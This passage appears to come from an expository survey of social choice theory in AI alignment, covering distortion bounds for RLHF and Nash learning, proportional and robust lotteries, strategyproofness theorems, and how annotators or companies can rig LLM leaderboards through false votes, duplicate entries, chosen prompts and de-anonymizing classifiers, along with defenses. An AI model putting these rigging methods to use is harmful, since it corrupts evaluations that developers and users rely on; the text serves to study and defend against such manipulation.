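Picking b isn't safe either. The same votes could come from 51 percent who give a 1 and b 0, and 49 percent who give both about 0.5 but slightly prefer b. Then a averages about 0.755 and b about 0.245. In at least one of the two cases, a rule that always names one winner will pick the option with the lower average, and the other option's average will be at least 2.9 times as high. Tossing a coin gives an average of 0.5 in both cases, and the better option's average is about 1.5 times that.

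In these examples, each person's utilities add up to 1. Without a limit like this, distortion could be infinite even with two options, because the 51 percent might get almost no utility from either one.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) reports earlier findings that, with m options, the distortion of any deterministic rule grows at least in proportion to m², and that of any randomized rule at least in proportion to √m. Plurality has the slowest possible growth among deterministic rules. Borda's rule and every rule that always picks the Condorcet winner have infinite distortion.

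For example, suppose three equal groups each have a different favorite, and everyone has the same second choice. The second choice beats each favorite by two to one, so it is both the Condorcet and the Borda winner. But if people value only their favorites, the second choice gives nobody any utility. The classical theory recommends plurality, a rule that most voting theorists reject, and Gölz and colleagues consider this a drawback of the theory.

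### Bounds for alignment methods

Gölz and colleagues get lower bounds on the loss by assuming that people's choices are noisy. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and picks a response with utility u over one with utility v with probability σ(β(u − v)). A larger β means people more reliably pick the response they value more. If people pick a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.6.

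The table gives their bounds on distortion for large β, assuming unlimited comparisons. The limit in the last column is on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and the benchmark there is the best policy within that limit.

| Method | No limit | Limited distance from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | at least about β, at most about β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |
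| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

The exact figure for Nash learning is (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), or 2.34 when β is 4.6. The proof bounds the S-shaped choice curve with straight lines. At this β, any two responses a and b satisfy

P(a beats b) − ½ ≤ 1.15 · U(a) − 0.49 · U(b),

where U is average utility. The same inequality holds when a or b is a random mixture. If a is the Nash policy and b is the best policy, the left side can't be negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. So 0.49 · U(b) is at most 1.15 · U(a), and the best policy is at most 2.34 times as good. The proof for Borda's rule uses such lines twice, which squares the bound to 5.5.

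No method can guarantee better than 2.34 in general if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose 19 percent of people assign utility 1 to response a and 0 to all others, while 81 percent assign 0 to a and 0.1 to all others. When a is compared with another response, the first group picks a 99 percent of the time and the second group picks the other response about 61 percent of the time, so every comparison comes out close to even. If there are many responses, no method can identify a, although its average utility is about 2.3 times that of the others. Several comparisons per person could reveal more, because the first group would choose a consistently. For several comparisons per person, Gölz and colleagues prove the same bound only for methods that give little probability to a response that loses to every other.

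RLHF does worse when the developer samples responses that the trained model can rarely produce. In a case adapted from the paper's proof, 96 percent of people assign a utility of 1 to response c, 0.22 to a and 0 to b. The other 4 percent assign 1 to b and 0 to both a and c. Almost every comparison involves c, so the reward model scores a and b by how often they beat c. Response b wins 4.9 percent of these comparisons, because of the 4 percent who prefer it, and a wins 4.6 percent. If c is far from the original model's usual behavior, the choice is between a and b, and training favors b even though a has about five times the average utility. Nash learning avoids this error because its opponent must also stay close to the original model.

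This failure requires a large mismatch between the sampled responses and the original model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match. They also show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. This matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

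### Averaging or majority rule

In the 60/40 example, Borda's rule picks y, which nobody ranks last, and majority rule picks x, which 40 percent rank last. Suppose everyone gives their favorite response a utility of 1 and their least favorite 0. Then x averages 0.6, and y averages 0.4 + 0.6s, where s is the utility the 60 percent give to y. Response y is better on average if s is above one third, and Borda's rule in effect sets s to one half. So if the 60 percent think y is almost as bad as z, majority rule gives the better result.

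According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda's rule rewards breadth of acceptability. This suits a chatbot that serves everyone with the same model, since a response that most people find decent may be better than one that a narrow majority loves. The usual objection is that the rule favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Borda's rule is also monotone, meaning that moving a response up in someone's ranking never hurts it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that maximal lotteries lack this property. In the earlier example of an uneven cycle, A beats B with probability 0.9 but is chosen only one sixth of the time. If A beat B with probability 0.6, the same as for the other two wins in the cycle, it would be chosen one third of the time.

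The case for majority-based rules is strongest when developers can't control which responses they compare. Duplic
responses and uneven sampling can change a Borda winner without anyone changing their mind. Nash learning also has the better guarantee on average utility, but this guarantee doesn't protect minorities. When 51 percent of people prefer one response and 49 percent prefer another, RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning both always produce the first.

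### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues propose that a response's probability should reflect the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons give only an upper bound on this share. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to every alternative, so its share can't exceed its lowest win probability against any of them. Kim and colleagues call this bound u and make each response's probability proportional to it.

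In the 60/40 example, u is 0.6 for x, 0.4 for y and 0 for z. These add up to 1, so the model produces x 60 percent of the time and y 40 percent, matching the groups' sizes. The match is worse for the three groups with a common second choice. That choice gets 40 percent although nobody ranks it first, and each group's favorite gets 20 percent instead of 33.

The method guarantees each response at least its fair share divided by the sum of the limits, which a developer can calculate from the comparisons. No method that uses only pairwise win probabilities can guarantee more than 2/M of the fair share in every case, where M is the number of responses. Always picking a Condorcet winner would leave the minority with nothing, so it is incompatible with proportional shares. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually shifts probability toward the response with the highest u. They also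 limit how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

The first test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. The movies chosen by RLHF and Nash learning beat a randomly chosen movie 77.8 and 77.1 percent of the time, but at least one group got none of its fair share. The proportional method's choices won only 59.9 percent of the time, but every group got at least 49 percent of its fair share. The win rate against a random movie is almost the same as a Borda score, so this measure favors RLHF.

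They then trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B and compared the results with those of direct preference optimization (DPO), which is equivalent to RLHF in the analysis by Gölz and colleagues. The win rates are against the original model, and "lowest share" is the smallest fraction of its fair share that any group received.

| Task | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Lowest share, proportional | Lowest share, DPO |
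|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite colors | 61.6% | 85.7% | 9% | 0% |
| Level of expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 14% | 13% |
| Writing style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 50% | 38% |

The color task used 1,000 simulated people and ten possible answers. For the other two tasks, GPT-4.1 made the comparisons and sorted the trained model's responses into groups, which adds noise. The method clearly helped some groups, but on the first two tasks the worst-off group still got less than a sixth of its share.

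### Respecting unanimous preferences

A real reward model can't set each response's score independently, because it calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a model can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first, which never happens under Borda's rule.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a one-voter example. Suppose responses have two features, and the voter cares half as much about the first as about the second. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.1, 0.1). The voter's scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the voter prefers c to b. But if training limits the overall size of the feature weights, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because a differs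 from the other two mainly in that feature. The model then scores c below b. With several voters, disagreement can have the same effect as the limit, since large differences in score make the model very wrong about disputed pairs.

Hollender and Kraiczy think of the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that a developer wants a model to follow. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another but still get a higher reward. They prove that this can happen even with more flexible reward models if their complexity has a fixed limit, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters.

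Linear reward models respect unanimous preferences under certain conditions, mainly that the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length. Even then, the model can contradict the majority's ranking. The result suggests that developers could reduce violations of unanimous preferences by choosing or reweighting comparisons, but they can't easily write pairs of responses that differ in an arbitrary direction.

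Procaccia and colleagues also change the weights to deal with near-duplicate responses. As Halpern and colleagues describe the method, it weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response, so several paraphrases of an answer together count for little more than one. Adding a near-duplicate then hardly changes the rewards, but someone still has to decide how to measure similarity.

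### Lotteries for comparing language models

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies maximal lotteries to leaderboards such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The lottery identifies a group of top models instead of a full ranking, but the result can depend heavily on who votes.

In one example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish-speaking users have cyclic preferences: they prefer model 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Each of these preferences holds in 80 percent of comparisons. If English speakers cast 51 percent of the votes, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the lottery gives it all the probability, even though it loses to model 3 in 80 percent of Spanish speakers' comparisons. If English speakers cast 49 percent, models 1 and 3 get 49.5 percent each and model 2 gets 1 percent.

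Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the lowest win rate against any opponent in any group of users. In this example, the lottery chooses model 1 with probability two thirds and model 2 with probability one third. The lottery's lowest win rate is 40 percent, compared with 20 percent for model 1 alone. If one model wins or ties every comparison in every group, always choosing that model is a robust lottery. When the groups are known but their relative sizes are uncertain, a linear program can find a robust lottery efficiently.

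On LMArena votes divided into four groups by language, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and had a higher win rate in its worst group. The evaluator has to decide which groups to consider, and adding another group cannot raise the guaranteed win rate.

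## Checking who can manipulate the choice

Annotators, users and companies often have a stake in what an agent chooses. They can try to change its choice by misreporting their preferences, adding options, or altering the comparisons it learns from. Each kind of manipulation needs its own check, because a rule that resists one may be open to another.

### Misreporting a ranking

Suppose three voters rank four options, and Borda's rule gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places. Two voters rank them A, B, C, D and the third ranks them B, A, C, D, so A wins by 8 points to 7. The third voter can make their favorite, B, win by ranking A last. Reporting B, C, D, A instead leaves B with 7 points but lowers A to 6.

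This trick would fail under any rule that picks Condorcet winners, because A beats every other option by at least two votes to one on both sets of ballots. But voters can manipulate those rules by creating a cycle. Suppose three voters rank three options, from best to worst, as ABC, CAB and BAC. A is the Condorcet winner. If the third voter reports BCA instead, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by two to one, and the maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance. If that voter values B at 1, A at 0.3 and C at 0, the false report raises their expected utility from 0.3 to about 0.43.

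### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Economists call a rule strategyproof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any rule qualifies. Their theorem covers rules that always name a single winner and let a finite number of voters rank the options in any order. If at least three options can win and the rule is strategyproof, one voter is a dictator, whose favorite among those options always wins.

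The proof leads back to Arrow's theorem. Suppose x wins under a strategyproof rule, and one voter then changes their ballot without moving any option from below x to above it. Then x must still win. If y won instead, the old ballot would have to rank x above y, since otherwise a voter with that ranking could gain by submitting the new ballot. The new ballot would have to rank y above x, since otherwise a voter with that ranking could gain by submitting the old one. So y would have moved from below x to above it, which contradicts the assumption.

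If we move any two options that can win to the top of every ballot, without changing which of the two each voter prefers, one of them must win, and we can rank it above the other. Doing this for every pair produces a group ranking that satisfies Arrow's conditions, so a single voter dictates it.

The theorem doesn't cover how often voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, or how much. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe how designers of machine-learned auctions measure such gains by using a program to search for the misreport that helps a bidder most. They warn that a weak search can miss the best misreport and make an auction look safer than it is. The same caution applies to testing a voting rule.

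### Rules that use chance

Allowing rules to choose partly at random makes more strategyproof rules possible. A randomized rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities lie behind their ranking. In 1977, Gibbard showed that every such rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or allows only two options to win. If there are at least three options and the rule must also pick any option that everyone ranks first, it must be a random dictatorship, which picks the top choice of a randomly drawn voter. Some voters may have a higher chance of being drawn than others.

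In the proof, a voter swaps two neighboring options, x and y, on their ballot. The swap may shift probability between x and y, but it can't change the probability of any other option. If it did, it would change the chance of getting one of the voter's top k options, for some k where the top k include both x and y or neither. A voter who cared only about that chance would gain by making the swap or by undoing it. The amount of probability that moves can therefore depend on how the other voters rank x against y, but not on where they place other options. Gibbard shows that such effects split into parts that depend on one voter alone and parts that come from votes between two options.

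One strategyproof rule picks each option with probability proportional to its Borda points. In the four-option example, A wins with probability 8/18, B with 7/18 and C with 3/18. If the third voter ranks A last, B's chance stays at 7/18, while A loses 2/18 to C and D, which the voter likes less. Lying no longer helps the voter, but C wins one time in six although all three voters prefer A.

### Reporting numbers instead of ranks

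With numerical scores, voters can also misreport by exaggerating. Suppose voters score options from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins. Two voters score A at 1 and B at 0.6, and a third honestly scores A at 0.9 and B at 1. A wins 2.9 to 2.2. If the third voter lowers A's score to 0, B wins 2.2 to 2.

Gibbard's version of the 1970s theorem covers ballots of any kind, so using scores doesn't protect a rule that names a single winner from manipulation. Aanund Hylland extended the result to cardinal decision schemes, which turn voters' reported utilities into a lottery over the options. With at least three options, the only strategyproof schemes that always pick a unanimous favorite are random dictatorships. Bhaskar Dutta, Hans Peters and Arunava Sen gave a new proof in 2007. A random dictatorship uses only the first choice of the voter it draws, so it ignores how strongly voters prefer one option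 to another.

### Annotators with a stake in the model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to the people who compare responses for language-model training. In one example, a developer fits a reward for each of two annotators and picks the response with the highest total reward. The first annotator values only one feature of a response, and the second values only another. Response a has 0.5 of each feature, while b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. The totals are 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the developer picks a.

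The first annotator prefers b. If they answer as though they disliked the second feature as much as they like the first, their fitted reward for a falls from 0.5 to 0. The totals become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, so b wins. The annotator doesn't have to state a number, because the developer infers the exaggerated preference from their comparisons.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic annotator can reduce the average reward from nearly the highest possible value to almost zero by claiming to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. They also prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average reward, where k is the number of annotators. Their proof turns a training method into a voting rule, which must either follow one annotator or choose between two fixed responses.

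Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of an annotator drawn at random, does no better in the worst case. Suppose each of 100 annotators values a different favorite at 1, they all value the same second choice at 0.99, and they value everything else at 0. Random dictatorship then gives an average reward of 0.01, while the shared second choice would give 0.99.

These results show how strategic annotators could manipulate the choice in a mathematical model, but they don't measure how often real annotators misreport their preferences. An annotator paid to compare summaries may not care which model the comparisons produce, but one who judges political answers might.

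### Voters without interests

These theorems don't apply if the voters are chance outcomes, as with Risky, Mild and None. The cases in which Risky cures the patient can't submit a false ranking to get Risky chosen. An agent that uses Borda's rule for such a choice can therefore ignore the rule's weakness to strategic voting.

People can still manipulate the agent in other ways. A drug company can enter its product twice, and a hospital can falsify its records. If patients report their own recovery, they can misreport it to influence which treatment the clinic offers next.

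### Adding options

Whoever proposes the actions can exploit any rule whose choice depends on which alternatives are offered. The doctor's mention of None showed that an option nobody would choose can change the Borda winner. A manipulator can help A against B by adding options that A beats more often than B does.

Quantile rules and expected utility with fixed utilities fully resist manipulation by added options, because they judge each action by its own outcomes. Majority-based rules resist it in part. To displace a Condorcet winner, a manipulator must add an option that at least ties with it. A maximal lottery also remains maximal when the new option is dominated by an existing one. The lottery does at least as well against the new option as against the option that dominates it, so it still wins at least half the time.

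All of this assumes that the agent knows the true win probabilities. When it has to estimate them, entering copies can help even if everyone agrees on the quality of the options. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this on public leaderboards of language models. It compares each copy of a model to an extra lottery ticket, because each copy gets its own random sample of votes. If two companies each enter one equally good model, each has an even chance of ranking first. If one of them enters three copies and the estimates vary independently, its chance rises to three quarters. The models on the leaderboard Arena (formerly LMArena) are close enough in quality for luck to matter. When the paper was written, the top model won only 58 percent of its comparisons with the model in 20th place.

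Their remedy, called You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the second copy scores higher by luck, its score is lowered to that of the first, so the company does no better than with the first copy alone. Hays and colleagues prove that the most a company can gain by not entering each model exactly once shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. Quadrupling the votes halves this limit. However, the platform must know which company owns each entry, or a company could enter copies under other names.

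### Altering the comparisons

A competitor might mislead a search engine that learns from duels by clicking on results that should lose. Some learners are easy to mislead. In the earlier example with a million rounds, Interleaved Filter drops an action after 34 consecutive losses. A manipulator who controlled the first 34 duels between None and Risky could get Risky dropped permanently. The learner would then settle on Mild, and its regret would grow by 0.01 per round, or about 10,000 in total.

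The method in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) avoids such permanent decisions. It is a version of sparring in which both copies run an algorithm that works for both fixed and changing preferences. Its regret is of order K ln T/Δ if preferences are fixed and the Condorcet winner beats every other action by at least Δ, and of order √(KT) if an adversary chooses the preferences in every round.

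The second guarantee limits what a manipulator can achieve. If a manipulator alters the win probabilities in C rounds, before seeing which actions the learner picks, the learner in effect faces changing preferences. Its regret, measured by the true preferences, rises by at most C. For three actions and a million rounds, √(KT) is about 1,700, so 34 altered rounds would add little by comparison. Saha and Gaillard also prove a sharper bound for corrupted preferences.

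The damage can be larger when a manipulator targets particular actions. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) studies actions described by d numerical features and proves that regret can be at least of order d√T + dC. The term dC comes from cases with d candidate actions, in which the manipulator hides an action's quality until the learner has compared it C times. The learner doesn't know which action is affected, so it has to test all of them that often. With ten features, a million rounds and C equal to 1,000, both terms are about 10,000, ignoring constants. Tampering with one comparison in a thousand can therefore add about as much regret as learning does without tampering. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) adds a term for late feedback to this lower bound.

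Protecting against false answers can increase regret even when nobody is tampering. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) analyzes a learner that compares its current choice with a random one nearby and moves toward the winner. Wider exploration limits the harm from false answers. But if the width shrinks like T^(−α), where T is the number of rounds, regret can be at least of order T^(1−α) even with honest feedback. Over a million rounds, widening exploration by reducing α from 0.25 to 0.1 raises T^(1−α) from about 32,000 to 250,000.

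Comparisons do have one advantage over numerical rewards, which is that a manipulator can do no more to a single comparison than reverse it. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) measures tampering with numerical rewards by the total size of the changes, because larger changes do more harm.

A manipulator can also influence the result without answering falsely, by choosing which comparisons take place. The Borda winner among the responses x, y and z depended on how often the developer sampled z. On a leaderboard, users write the prompts, so they can favor a model by asking only questions it answers well, even if they vote honestly.

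### Moving a model up a public ranking

People can manipulate public leaderboards through votes, entries and prompts. Most leaderboards fit a Bradley–Terry model, so they approximate Borda's rule, and a vote between two models can therefore change the rating of a third. If model A has often beaten model C, a false vote for C against model B raises C's rating, and A's rating also rises because its wins over C count for more.

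*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used this effect in simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. With 20,000 added votes, a manipulator who interfered only when the target model appeared raised it by 4 places on average. A manipulator who used every vote raised it by about 10 places, and could still raise it by 5 or 6 when the target never appeared.

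These figures are for a manipulator who knows which models they are comparing, but the site hides the names. Min and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognize 25 models by their answers, and it was right about 79 percent of the time. In a smaller simulation with these models and about 23,000 real votes, the two strategies still gained 5 and 3 places on average.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (*Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026) compared several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. They added at most 10,000 votes or ten copies of a model and recorded how far each target rose.

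| Manipulation | What the manipulator controls | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Cast each vote for whichever model helps the target most | reports | 20 places |
| Vote for the target, or for the weaker model if the target is absent | reports | 15 places |
| Enter copies of the most helpful other model | options | 15 places |
| Write prompts in the target's best language | comparisons | 15 places |
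| Enter copies and choose prompts | options and comparisons | 45 places |

The rise of 45 places is exceptional. The combined method moved only nine models up by more than ten places, while the voting strategy in the first row moved 23 up that far. Using copies alone typically gained one to seven places. Models rose most easily when several others were just ahead of them. In some cases, choosing prompts worked with as few as 500 added votes. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place through prompts in Hungarian.

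Neither team manipulated a live ranking. Fleisig and colleagues find that the number of votes a manipulator needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. LMArena's text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so a similar effect there would take around 500,000 votes. The smaller leaderboards for coding and search are closer in size to the one Fleisig and colleagues tested. Small rankings can also be fragile without an attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can change which models rank at the top, and gives a method for finding those votes.

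### Restricting preferences and taking medians

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. If their preferences follow a known pattern, honest voting can be the best strategy. Suppose five people want answers of 50, 80, 100, 200 and 400 words, and each prefers lengths closer to their ideal. If the agent uses the median, it writes 100 words. The person who wants 400 can't raise the median by asking for more, and asking for less than 100 would lower it. If the agent used the average instead, honest reports would produce 166 words, but that person could get 400 by reporting 1,570.

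Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to reward models. They fit a reward to each annotator's comparisons, take the median weight for each feature, and judge policies cautiously to allow for estimation errors. They assume the developer can adjust each feature independently. Then only the sign of each median weight matters, so an annotator who already wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating. If the comparisons cover the features well, the possible gain from misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator.

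The assumption rules out the paper's own example of manipulation, in which getting more of the first feature meant giving up the second. Similar trade-offs arise in language models, such as between brevity and detail. The median can also underweight a minority's strong preferences. The method guarantees a high average reward only if the median weight is close to the mean.

### Changing the points, limiting votes and detecting fraud

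Another defense is to make differences near the bottom of a ballot count less. With 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ points for the four places, A wins the opening example by 2.5 to 2. If the third voter ranks A last, A still wins by 2.25 to 2. The theorem implies that voters can manipulate this rule on other ballots, but it seems to help in practice. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on two Pacific island countries, Kiribati, which uses Borda's rule in some elections, and Nauru, which uses these fractional points. Politicians and voters tried the same tactics in both countries, but the tactics had far less effect in Nauru. When Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea to model rankings, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, though the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

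One proposed defense against manipulators who choose their prompts is to group prompts by topic or language and give each group equal weight. A flood of Hungarian prompts would then count no more than a few. But Hungarian would also count as much as English, no matter how few people use it, and a manipulator could still choose prompts from a category that the platform doesn't track.

Limiting how many votes each user can cast makes large attacks harder. At 50 votes per account per day, 500,000 votes would take 1,000 accounts ten days. Requiring users to log in makes those accounts harder to create. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend stopping users from skipping many comparisons, because a manipulator could otherwise skip until the target appears.

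Detecting false votes is less reliable. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a vote if the losing model had more than a 70 percent chance of winning, based on its past record. Their manipulation strategies still gained 6 or 7 places, compared with 9 or 10 under a much looser filter. Such a filter also discards honest votes for the weaker model, which makes the stronger one look better than it is. A statistical test for unusual voters detected one of their two strategies. But when the manipulator cast about 20 percent of their votes normally, the test detected only 20 percent of cases, and the manipulator kept more than 85 percent of the gain.

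Computational difficulty offers little protection against manipulation in practice. Finding a successful misreport under Borda's rule is easy for one voter. For two voters working together it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, but a manipulator needs only a method that often works. Fleisig and colleagues found the most helpful copies and languages for all 55 models in less than five minutes on one processor.
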